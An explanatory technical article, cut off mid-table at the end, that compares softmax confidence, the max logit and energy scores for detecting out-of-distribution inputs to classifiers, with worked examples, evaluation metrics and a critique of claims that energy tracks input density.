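# Energy scores and softmax confidence for detecting unfamiliar inputs: what separates them, when each works, and what each costs

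## What are softmax confidence and the energy score, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that a trained classifier is not equipped to classify. A classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples. Its developers usually assume that every input it receives will come from the same distribution as its training data, which *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls the closed-world assumption. Real use quickly breaks this assumption. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises certain types of skin lesion. In a clinic, it may receive a picture of another skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, and it will still name one of its lesion types.

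An input is in-distribution, or familiar, if it is of the kind the classifier was trained on and belongs to one of its classes. It is out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, if it belongs to none of the classes or comes from a different source of data. Softmax confidence and the energy score are two of the ways to tell them apart that need the least computation, since they use only numbers the classifier already computes. Softmax confidence is the probability the classifier gives its top class. The energy score combines the raw scores of all the classes into one number. Both are post-hoc detectors, meaning that an engineer can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it.

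### From an input to a class

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K raw numbers, the logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x). In a neural network, successive layers convert the input into a list of features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of those features for each class. A logit can be any real number, and a larger one means more evidence for its class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

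p_i(x) = exp f_i(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Suppose a classifier knows only cats, dogs and horses, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which total 413.5. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of roughly 97.6% for cat, 1.8% for dog and 0.7% for horse.

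The three probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the photograph shows, with no option for "none of these". A picture of a bicycle could get a probability of a third for each animal, which would be a warning, but this is uncommon in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain that the exponential grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

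### Softmax confidence

Softmax confidence, also known as maximum softmax probability or MSP, is the largest of the K probabilities:

MSP(x) = max_i p_i(x)

Softmax confidence lies between 1/K and 1, where K is the number of classes, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for later methods and tested it on images, text and speech.

Sorting inputs by softmax confidence still works fairly well, despite the result with random noise. In that experiment, softmax confidence ranked a real digit above a noise image about 90% of the time, because the real digits received even higher probabilities. But a confidence of 91% shouldn't be read as a 91% chance of being right. Ten years later, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the method as "a useful baseline rather than a sufficient safety mechanism".

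### The energy score

The word "energy" comes from physics by way of a branch of machine learning. An energy-based model, an approach usually credited to LeCun and colleagues (2006), assigns every possible input a single number E(x) and turns it into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Low energy means a likely input. Z is the sum (strictly, the integral) of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs. For most such models nobody can compute Z or even estimate it reliably, so the energies rank inputs by density but don't give the densities themselves.

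Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, noticed that any classifier already contains a function of this kind. They took the logit of class y, with its sign reversed, as the energy of the pair (x, y). Summing over the classes then gives an energy for the input alone:

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp f_i(x)

Grathwohl and colleagues then trained networks both to classify images and to model the images' density with this quantity. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) showed that the same expression can flag unfamiliar inputs when computed on ordinary trained classifiers, without the density training. Their general formula also has a temperature T, which divides the logits before the exponential and multiplies the logarithm after it; at T = 1 it reduces to the line above. They also argued that the score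 is aligned with the density of the inputs. This is a much stronger claim than saying the score detects unfamiliar inputs well, and the formula alone does not establish it.

For the cat photograph, E(x) = −log 413.5, or about −6.02. Suppose a bicycle produces the logits 2, −2 and −3. Each is exactly 4 lower than the cat's, a change that cancels out in the softmax, so the classifier is again 97.6% sure of "cat", but the energy rises to −2.02. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real pictures, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. One CIFAR-10 picture received a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a photograph of a house number from another dataset, SVHN, received 0.99 and −7.11. This single chosen pair illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how often it helps.

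By the formula, familiar inputs should have low energy but high softmax confidence. Liu and colleagues therefore flip the sign and use the negative energy, −E(x) = log Σ_i exp f_i(x), so that a higher score means a more familiar input, as it does for softmax confidence. *DAVIS* (2026), a paper on post-hoc detectors, follows the same convention. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, prints Liu's formula but then says that unfamiliar inputs usually get the lower free energy, which is backwards.

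### From a score to a decision

To turn either score into a detector, an engineer picks a threshold τ and flags every input whose score is at or below it. Liu and colleagues choose τ so that a high fraction of familiar data, usually 95%, passes. For example, the engineer might take 1,000 familiar inputs held out from training, compute −E(x) for each, and set τ at the fiftieth lowest value, so that 950 pass.

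This step matters more for energy than for softmax confidence, because energy has no fixed range. A negative energy of 7 may be high for one network and low for another.

The procedure needs no unfamiliar inputs, which helps because nobody can collect examples of everything a system might meet. But the engineer learns only one of the two error rates. About 5% of familiar inputs will raise a false alarm, as long as they keep coming from the same source. The engineer won't know how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses until somebody tests it on some.

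### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers run that test by taking one dataset as familiar and others as unfamiliar, and comparing the scores. A small invented example shows how the two standard measures work. Twenty familiar and twenty unfamiliar images receive these negative energies:

| Negative energy | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 9 |
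| 12 | 18 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. The 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar images form 400 pairs. Each of the eighteen familiar images at 12 scores higher than nineteen unfamiliar ones, which accounts for 342 pairs. The familiar image at 4 scores higher than ten, and the one at 2 scores higher than none. The AUROC is therefore 352/400, or 88%. Chance is 50% and a perfect ranking is 100%. The calculation uses no threshold, and Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the result is the same whichever group is labeled "positive".

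FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, depends on which group is labeled positive. The threshold is set so that the detector classifies 95% of the positive group correctly, and FPR95 is the fraction of the other group that it misclassifies at that threshold.

Liu and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive. In the example, a threshold of 3.5 accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar images and ten of the twenty unfamiliar ones, so FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted, is 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats unfamiliar inputs as positive. A threshold of 7 flags nineteen of the twenty unfamiliar images and two of the twenty familiar ones, so FPR95, now the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, is 10%. The detector and the forty scores are the same in both cases, but neither figure can be converted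 into the other without those scores.

The two definitions of FPR95 are easy to confuse because papers differ on which inputs count as positive. The first version of OpenOOD counted familiar inputs as positive, and version 1.5 switched to unfamiliar ones. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but switch between the definitions without saying so. They proposed calling the version with familiar inputs as positive FPR95-ID and the version with unfamiliar inputs as positive FPR95-OOD. The field has still not settled on one version, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) again takes familiar inputs as positive.

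The choice can change which detector looks better. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated scores for several imaginary detectors, including two with the same AUROC of 84.7%. When errors were counted from one side, the first detector had an error rate of 61% and the second 46%. When they were counted from the other side, the first had 46% and the second 80%.

Liu's version is closer to how an engineer would set up a detector, because the threshold comes from familiar data alone. In the OpenOOD v1.5 version, the threshold comes from the unfamiliar test images, so it changes with each test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to such thresholds because a deployed system has to use a single one. They recommend tuning the threshold on familiar data, or on a separate set of unfamiliar inputs, and then keeping it fixed across all tests.

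Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. The threshold of 3.5 flags 5% of familiar images and half of the unfamiliar ones. If 100 of every 10,000 images are unfamiliar, the detector raises 495 false alarms and 50 correct ones, so about one flag in eleven is correct even though the AUROC is 88%.

### Near and far unfamiliar inputs

The result of any such test depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. Inputs are called near if they resemble the training classes and far if they don't. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count pictures from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, which also show specific objects, such as bottles and apples, but from outside the ten classes. Their far inputs are digits, textures and scenery. They removed more than a thousand Tiny ImageNet pictures whose subjects overlapped with the CIFAR classes, such as cats,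 because a detector is right to accept those.

In an early experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel, softmax confidence was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs that were closer to the training data. They trained a network to label parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles, then used softmax confidence to pick out words from other sources. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but 61%, not far above chance, for weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

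The boundary between near and far is partly conventional. Yang and colleagues used "near" for data that differ from the training set only in what they depict, and "far" for data that also look obviously different. That distinction works for a training set with ten classes, but ImageNet, a photograph collection, has 1,000, and Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say what lies close to such a varied set. They instead sorted its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so the finding that near inputs are harder to detect partly reflects how the groups were defined. The labels can also change between benchmark versions. iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, counted as near in the first OpenOOD and as far in version 1.5.

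### Unfamiliar is not the same as misclassified

A classifier can also be wrong about a familiar input, as when it takes a dog for a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting these errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate problems, although they used softmax confidence for both. On CIFAR-10, confidence separated correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of 93%. The misclassified pictures had an average confidence of 80% and unfamiliar pictures of scenery had an average of 72%, so a picture that scores 75% could easily be either.

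In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a general objection on this overlap. They argue that detectors built on a classifier's uncertainty conflate being uncertain with being out-of-distribution, which causes irreducible errors. A classifier may be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a dog, but Zhang and colleagues still count the photograph as in-distribution because "dog" is one of the classes and remains the right answer.

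How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged input. A clinic that sends every flagged image to a doctor may also want flags on familiar images that the model misclassified, but an out-of-distribution benchmark counts each of those flags as a false alarm.

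## What does the energy score keep that softmax confidence throws away?

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the logits. The energy score also depends on their overall level, and a few lines of algebra separate the two effects.

### Splitting the energy into two parts

Let m(x), the max logit, be the largest of the K logits. Every term exp f_i(x) in the energy formula equals exp m(x) times exp(f_i(x) − m(x)). All K terms share the factor exp m(x), so it comes out of the sum:

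Σ_i exp f_i(x) = exp m(x) · Σ_i exp(f_i(x) − m(x))

The logarithm turns this product into a sum of two parts:

−E(x) = m(x) + r(x), where r(x) = log Σ_i exp(f_i(x) − m(x))

Softmax confidence is exp m(x) divided by Σ_i exp f_i(x). The factor exp m(x) cancels, which leaves 1 / Σ_i exp(f_i(x) − m(x)), and therefore:

log MSP(x) = −r(x)

Taking logarithms preserves the order of positive numbers, so ranking inputs by softmax confidence is the same as ranking them by −r alone, without the max logit.

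Good software already computes the energy in these two parts. The exponential of a large logit can be too large for a computer to store, and subtracting the max logit first prevents that. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives this as the numerically stable method. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyses its rounding errors, writing r as log(1 + s), where s is the sum over every class except the top one.

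The term r measures ambiguity and grows as the other classes' logits approach the top one. The top class contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum and each other class contributes between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 1 and K, and r lies between 0 and log K. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 2.3 for 10 classes and 6.9 for 1,000, reached only when all the logits are equal. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) gives the same limits and describes negative energy as a smooth approximation of the max logit. For the cat photograph with logits 6, 2 and 1, m is 6 and r is only 0.025.

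The correction can be much larger when there are many classes, even if all the other logits are far below the top one. Suppose the top logit is 10 and all the others are 3. With 10 classes, r is 0.008 and softmax confidence is 99%. With 1,000 classes, the max logit is still 10, but the 999 small contributions add up, so r rises to 0.65 and softmax confidence falls to 52%.

### Three inputs that the scores rank differently

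Suppose the classifier of cats, dogs and horses receives three inputs, with the logits below.

| Input | Logits | Max logit m | Ambiguity r | Softmax confidence | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10, 2, 1 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 10.0 |
| Weak | 5, −3, −4 | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 5.0 |
| Split | 10, 10, 1 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 10.7 |

The strong and weak inputs differ only in energy, like the cat and bicycle photographs earlier. The two scores disagree on the split input, which has the lowest softmax confidence of the three but the highest negative energy. The energy formula sums over classes, so two logits of 10 give a higher negative energy than one, and ambiguity counts as a sign of familiarity.

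The split input could be a picture of a small, fluffy dog that looks rather like a cat, or a picture of a fox, and the logits could be the same in both cases. The high negative energy correctly marks the dog as familiar, while the low softmax confidence correctly marks the fox as unfamiliar.

### Why probabilities alone cannot give the energy

Each logit of the weak input is 5 lower than the corresponding logit of the strong input. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp c, so no probability changes. The max logit rises by c, r stays the same, and negative energy rises by c.

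The converse also holds. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how AI agents choose tools, includes a proof that two sets of logits give identical softmax outputs if and only if they differ by the same constant in every entry. So the full list of probabilities determines every gap between logits, and hence r, but not their level. Applying the energy formula to the log probabilities doesn't recover the level, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the result is log 1 = 0 for every input.

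This matters when an engineer uses a classifier through a service that returns only probabilities, because they can compute softmax confidence but not the energy score or the max logit. One raw logit would be enough to recover both, since −E(x) = f_i(x) − log p_i(x) for any class i. For the cat photograph, that is 6 − log 0.976, or about 6.02.

*Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) describes a way of compressing a model's output layer that removes the component shared by all the logits, because the softmax doesn't depend on it. Some models apply a nonlinear function to the logits before the softmax, and for those the method has to restore the shared component first, or the predictions could change. An energy detector would also need the component restored. If it varies from input to input, removing it can change the order of the energy scores while every probability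 stays the same.

Grathwohl and colleagues described the level of the logits as an extra degree of freedom and trained it to represent the density of the inputs. The usual classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not constrain that level. This weakens the claim that energy tracks density.

### The max logit as a score by itself

If softmax confidence falls short because it discards the level of the logits, the simplest remedy is to use the largest logit directly. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for classifiers with hundreds of classes or more. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes look alike, so a classifier may divide its probability among several of them even when an image resembles its training data. Softmax confidence is then low because the exact class is hard to determine, and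 the detector wrongly flags the image as unfamiliar.

Their results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, the average AUROC was 90.08% for softmax confidence and 90.22% for the max logit. On Places365, which has photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the average was 76.0% for softmax confidence and 85.8% for the max logit. Those averages include tests on artificial noise and blobs as well as real pictures, and the gain varied between tests. On the test closest to the training data, which used photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

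Rearranging the two formulas gives m(x) = −E(x) + log MSP(x), so the max logit is the sum of the negative energy and the log of the softmax confidence. If a familiar input scores higher than an unfamiliar one on both, it must also have a higher max logit.

The max logit's AUROC need not lie between those of softmax confidence and energy. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compared the three scores on four ImageNet networks, averaging over near and far unfamiliar inputs. The max logit came between the other two on three of the networks, including ViT-B/16, where the AUROC was 79.8% for softmax confidence, 75.9% for the max logit and 70.7% for energy. On ResNet-50 the max logit was marginally the best, with 83.0% against 82.7% for energy and 80.6% for softmax confidence. This can happen because softmax confidence and energy misrank different pairs of inputs, and their sum can correct some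 of both scores' mistakes.

Keeping the level of the logits has a drawback because some classes have higher logits than others for reasons unrelated to the input. Guarrera and colleagues examined the CIFAR-10 network from Liu's experiments and found that the typical max logit differed from class to class. A single threshold that flags 5% of familiar images overall therefore flags more than 5% in some classes and less in others, and the overall rate changes if the mix of classes changes. They proposed a separate threshold for each predicted class.

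Gursoy and Mansard tried another correction, subtracting each class's average logit on familiar images before calculating the energy. The average AUROC was 81.3%, against 81.8% for the ordinary energy score, so removing these offsets did not improve detection by itself.

### Is softmax confidence a "biased scoring function"?

Liu and colleagues derived the same relation as log MSP(x) = E(x) + m(x). Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher max logit, so the two terms move in opposite directions. They concluded from this that softmax confidence is a "biased scoring function" and no longer suitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

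The paper's two real pictures, the CIFAR-10 picture and the house number, have almost the same softmax confidence, but their energies differ by 4.08. Nearly all of that gap comes from the max logit. The house number's confidence of 0.99 means that r is about 0.01, so its max logit was about 7.10. For the CIFAR-10 picture, r was close to zero and the max logit was close to 11.19. The pair seems to support the paper's argument, but the max logit alone would have separated the two pictures just as well.

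The relation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. "Biased" here means that softmax confidence differs from negative energy by an amount that varies between inputs, which is a defect only if negative energy is the right standard. *ETran* (2023), which uses energy to predict how well a trained model will transfer to a new task, repeats the argument and states the standard explicitly, saying that softmax confidence is no longer proportional to the density of the inputs. This assumes that energy tracks the density.

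*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) is about recognising requests that a dialogue system wasn't built to handle. It goes further and presents the relation as a theoretical proof that energy outperforms softmax confidence, on the grounds that the max logit restrains the energy score and so reduces overconfidence. But an identity between two scores cannot show which of them detects unfamiliar inputs better. One could equally rewrite it as −E(x) = m(x) − log MSP(x) and argue against energy because the score contains the log of softmax confidence with its sign reversed.

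Which score works better depends on how m and r differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Given one of each, softmax confidence ranks them correctly if the familiar input has the lower r, and negative energy does so if the familiar input has the higher m + r. If the strong input in the table is familiar and the weak one is unfamiliar, energy ranks them correctly and softmax confidence gives a tie. If the split input is the unfamiliar one instead, softmax confidence ranks the pair correctly and energy doesn't.

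People usually expect a familiar input to have a higher max logit and less ambiguity than an unfamiliar one. When both are true, the max logit already ranks the pair correctly, and adding r can only reduce the margin or reverse the order. Energy can therefore improve on the max logit only when the familiar input is the more ambiguous of the two. This does happen, for example when a familiar dog resembles several breeds in the training set while an unfamiliar object weakly resembles just one class. Whether it happens often enough to matter has to be tested, and the answer may differ between networks.

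### Opposite signs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) focus on this dependence on the network. They remove the logarithm from negative energy, which leaves the exponential of the max logit plus the exponentials of all the other logits. They write log MSP as the max logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits. In their account, energy adds the logits below the top one, softmax confidence subtracts them, and the max logit leaves them out.

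One paper compared these scores on three networks trained on ImageNet. Softmax confidence had the lowest error rate on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3, and the max logit on Swin Transformer. The paper infers that the appropriate sign varies between networks.

The inference is reasonable, but the change of sign is only half of the difference between energy and softmax confidence. The log-sum-exp that softmax confidence subtracts includes the max logit, which therefore cancels. In terms of m and r, the scores are:

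| Score | Weight on m | Weight on r |
|---|---|---|
| Negative energy | 1 | 1 |
| Max logit | 1 | 0 |
| log MSP | 0 | −1 |

Moving from energy to the max logit removes the reward for ambiguity. Moving from the max logit to softmax confidence adds a penalty for ambiguity and discards the level of the logits. When softmax confidence beats energy on some network, the cause could be a misleading r in the energy score or an uninformative m, and the max logit's result helps to tell which. On ResNet-50d the max logit came second and energy last, which suggests that the reward for ambiguity was at least part of energy's problem there.

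Shijo and colleagues also sorted each image's logits from largest to smallest and checked which positions separated familiar from unfamiliar images. In Eva, a large network, the second and 350th largest logits overlapped heavily between the two groups, while the 190th and 900th separated them about as well as the max logit did. In ResNet-50d, the second largest again overlapped, but the 350th was useful for telling them apart. Energy makes little use of these lower logits, since a logit 7 below the top one adds less than a thousandth as much to the sum.

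Their own detector, ATLI, starts with the max logit and adds or subtracts some lower-ranked logits, after putting each rank on a common scale. It chooses the ranks and signs by comparing training images with artificial unfamiliar examples, half made by blending two images from different classes and half by sampling improbable features. ATLI is less simple than the original scores because the engineer has to repeat this selection for every network.

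### Temperature

Changing the temperature T in Liu's general formula also changes how much the lower logits count. Softmax confidence can have a temperature too, which divides every logit before the softmax.

As T approaches 0, negative energy approaches the max logit, because *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* bounds the difference between them by T log K. As T grows, the exponentials become almost linear and the lower logits count nearly as much as the top one. For large T:

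−E_T(x) ≈ T log K + the mean of the K logits

The term T log K is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. At a very high temperature, the energy score therefore ranks inputs by their mean logit, which is a weak indicator of whether any class fits the input well. At T = 1, the strong input (10, 2, 1) and an unfamiliar input with logits (6, 5, 5) have negative energies of 10.0 and 6.6, which is the right order. Their mean logits are 4.3 and 5.3, so at a high temperature the unfamiliar input gets the higher score.

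Experiments suggest that the mean logit is a poor detector in practice too. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that familiar and unfamiliar inputs often have similar mean logits, even though the familiar ones have a higher peak and lower values elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the mean logit as a detector on classifiers that can give one image several labels. Its AUROC was 47.9% on one dataset and 55.5% on another, close to chance, while the max logit reached about 90% on both. Those classifiers don't use a softmax, so the evidence for softmax classifiers is indirect.

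By contrast, softmax confidence approaches 1/K for every input as T grows, but small differences remain. Confidence stays higher for inputs with a larger average gap between the top logit and the others. That gap is 8.5 for the strong input and 1 for the input with logits 6, 5 and 5, so softmax confidence still ranks them correctly.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, found that raising the temperature made softmax confidence better at detecting unfamiliar images for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with little further gain above T = 100. They attribute the improvement to differences in how the lower logits are spread. A picture of a dog has a fairly high logit for "cat" and a very low one for "truck", whereas the lower logits of an unfamiliar picture tend to be closer together. At moderate temperatures, the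 wider spread reduces the confidence of familiar images, and a higher temperature shrinks this effect. Their full method, ODIN, also makes a small change to the input image, so its main results don't measure the effect of temperature alone.

Liang, Hou and colleagues later used the average gap as a score, which they call LogitGap. Its formula matches the one that Liang, Li and Srikant obtained for softmax confidence at high temperature. LogitGap uses the lower logits more fully than softmax confidence does at T = 1. But adding a constant to every logit doesn't change LogitGap either, so it still discards the overall logit level that the energy score keeps.

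Because high temperatures had worked in ODIN, Liu and colleagues tried them with energy. When they raised T from 1 to 1,000 on their CIFAR-10 network, the detector wrongly accepted a larger share of unfamiliar images. They settled on T = 1, which also removes the need to tune the temperature. They did not test temperatures below 1, which bring the score closer to the max logit and might have worked better.

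## Does low energy mean that an input resembles the training data?

Low energy often means that an input resembles the training data, but this isn't guaranteed, even for a well-trained classifier. Liu and colleagues conclude that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs", but the mathematics concerns a density that the classifier implies. Ordinary training does little to make that density match the data. When energy does track familiarity, it is mostly because of the features that networks learn.

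### The argument for density

As in any energy-based model, a classifier's energy implies a density over inputs:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z = Σ_i exp f_i(x) / Z

By definition, ranking inputs by negative energy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by p(x). For low energy to mean that an input resembles the training data, p(x) must also be high where those data are dense, and Liu and colleagues argue from the training loss that it is.

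Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for an example of class y is:

L = −log p_y(x) = −f_y(x) + log Σ_j exp f_j(x)

Reducing the loss L raises the logit of the true class and lowers the others. In a trained network, the true class usually has the largest logit, and negative energy is close to the largest logit. Liu and colleagues infer from this that training lowers the energy of the training data overall. New inputs of the same kind should then have low energy too.

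*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) restates the case more formally. The paper uses energy in conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of possible classes and guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability. Energy is used to make the sets larger for difficult inputs. The paper justifies this by proving that energy is a valid measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

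The proof defines epistemic uncertainty as −log p(x), where p is the density above, and rearranges the formula to show that energy equals this uncertainty times the temperature, plus a constant. The result is correct, but it concerns only the density that the model implies, and it would hold even for a network with random weights, provided Z is finite. The text then cites Liu and colleagues to equate this density with that of the data, so it adds no independent support for that claim.

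The same paper has better evidence that energy reflects difficulty. In one CIFAR-100 example, a correctly classified image and a badly misclassified one had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.998, but negative energies of 32.5 and 14.1. Across the test set, negative energy tended to fall as the true class ranked lower among the predictions. The paper includes a theorem that this must happen on average, but the proof assumes most of the result, namely that correctly classified inputs have larger top logits.

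Energy also made the prediction sets smaller. With one standard method on CIFAR-100 and a 99% guarantee, the average set shrank from 25.8 classes to 22.9. These results are useful, but they concern familiar images and could hold even if energy did not track density.

### What a training step does to the energy

A short calculation tests the claim that cross-entropy lowers the energy of training examples. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is p_y − 1 for the true class and p_j for any other class j. A gradient step of size η on the logits therefore makes these changes:

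Δf_y = η(1 − p_y), and Δf_j = −η p_j for every other class

The derivative of negative energy with respect to f_j is p_j. For a small step, the change in negative energy is therefore the sum of each logit's change times its probability:

Δ(−E) ≈ η(p_y − Σ_j p_j²)

If the true class has the highest probability, every p_j is at most p_y. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the sum of their squares is also at most p_y, so the bracket can't be negative and Liu's argument holds. If another class has the highest probability, the bracket can be negative, and when it is, the step raises the energy of a training example.

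| Probability of true class | Other probabilities | p_y − Σ p_j² | Effect on energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.14 | Falls |
| 0.999 | 0.0005, 0.0005 | 0.001 | Barely falls |
| 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1 | −0.56 | Rises |

Most networks eventually classify nearly all their training examples correctly, so the last row matters mainly early in training or for mislabelled examples. The middle row matters more because it shows that the downward push on energy almost disappears once the network is confident. The network can become confident about both very common and rare kinds of image, and the loss then has little further effect on the energy of either.

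The logit changes also sum to zero, since the true class's logit rises by η(1 − p_y) and the other logits together fall by the same amount. The step leaves the mean logit unchanged and lowers the energy only by spreading the logits apart, which also raises softmax confidence. Cross-entropy therefore has no separate mechanism for making the energy score reflect data density.

The calculation treats the logits as if they could change independently. A real training step changes the network's weights, which also changes the logits of other inputs, including unfamiliar ones. Nothing in the loss raises the energy of the unfamiliar inputs. A true density must integrate to 1, so it can rise in one place only by falling elsewhere, but cross-entropy doesn't impose this trade-off.

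### Many energies fit the same classifier

Adding the same amount to all of an input's logits does not change the softmax output. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications*, point out that this amount can be any function c(x) of the input, and conclude that standard training does not optimise p(x) at all.

For any trained classifier and any density q(x), adding c(x) = E(x) + log q(x) to every logit changes the negative energy to −E(x) + c(x) = log q(x). Here q could be the true density of the training data, or a density that ranks the same inputs in the opposite order. The classifier's predictions, accuracy and cross-entropy loss are the same in both cases, however much labelled data is used.

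In an appendix, Akhavan Attar and colleagues include the same free term, writing the logit of class y as roughly log P(x|y) + log P(y) + C(x), where C(x) contains everything that depends only on the input, including −log P(x). If C(x) is zero, the exponentials of the logits sum to P(x), and negative energy is exactly the log density. If C(x) is −log P(x), each logit is the log probability of its class, and the energy is zero for every input. The cross-entropy loss is the same in both cases.

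Grathwohl and colleagues avoid the problem by training the density directly. They split the log probability of an image and its label into log p(y|x) + log p(x). They train the first term with cross-entropy. To train the second, they lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of artificial images to which the model currently assigns high probability. They make these images by starting from noise or an earlier sample and repeatedly moving towards lower energy, with some random variation at each step. The extra objective makes training less stable, and Sustek and colleagues report that training often diverges and has to be restarted from a saved point.

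If energy detected unfamiliar inputs because it reflects density, this training should have made it a better detector. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first two columns come from one network by Grathwohl and colleagues, and the third comes from the ordinary classifier that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Unfamiliar images | Density-trained network, log p(x) | Same network, softmax confidence | Ordinary classifier, energy |
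|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 67% | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67% | 87% | 87% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 75% | 79% | 78% |

The density-trained network's softmax confidence was the better detector on all three sets. The energy of the ordinary classifier, which had no density training, was better still on SVHN. That last comparison is between two different networks, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that energy works because it measures density.

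One explanation is that the trained density was inaccurate, and another is that density is the wrong thing to measure. Glow, a generative model that computes its density exactly, had an AUROC of 5% on SVHN in the same experiments, so it almost always gave house numbers a higher density than images from CIFAR-10, the dataset it was trained on. Liu and colleagues cite this kind of failure as a reason not to use generative models, but it is also in tension with their case for energy.

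Grathwohl and colleagues suggest that an input can have a high density and still be very unlike a typical sample. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence would practically never occur, because almost every sequence the coin produces has close to 600 heads. A detector based on probability alone would still rate it as the most familiar.

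### A case where the true density is known

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, work out when energy does equal the log density. Li also co-wrote the paper by Liu and colleagues. They assume that each class follows a Gaussian distribution, that all classes are equally common, and that they share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely and in which directions the data spread. With μ_i as the mean of class i, the correct class probabilities come from these logits:

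f_i(x) = −½ (x − μ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_i)

Each logit is minus half the squared distance to the class mean, measured relative to the spread of the data. With these logits, negative energy equals the log density plus a constant, so a threshold on energy gives the same decisions as a threshold on the true density. Morteza and Li call this score GEM. If some classes are more common than others, each term in the sum also needs a weight.

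But the last layer of a neural network computes weighted sums, not squared distances. Expanding the formula gives a term −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is the same for every class, and a remainder that is linear in x. The shared term is an instance of c(x). It cancels in the softmax, so a linear layer can produce exactly the correct probabilities without it, but the resulting energy is no longer aligned with the density.

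A one-dimensional example that Morteza and Li use for softmax confidence shows how large the difference can be. Two classes have means of 2 and −2, each with a variance of 1. A linear classifier with logits 2x − 2 and −2x − 2 gives the correct class probabilities everywhere.

| Input x | Softmax confidence | Log density, up to a constant | Negative energy of linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
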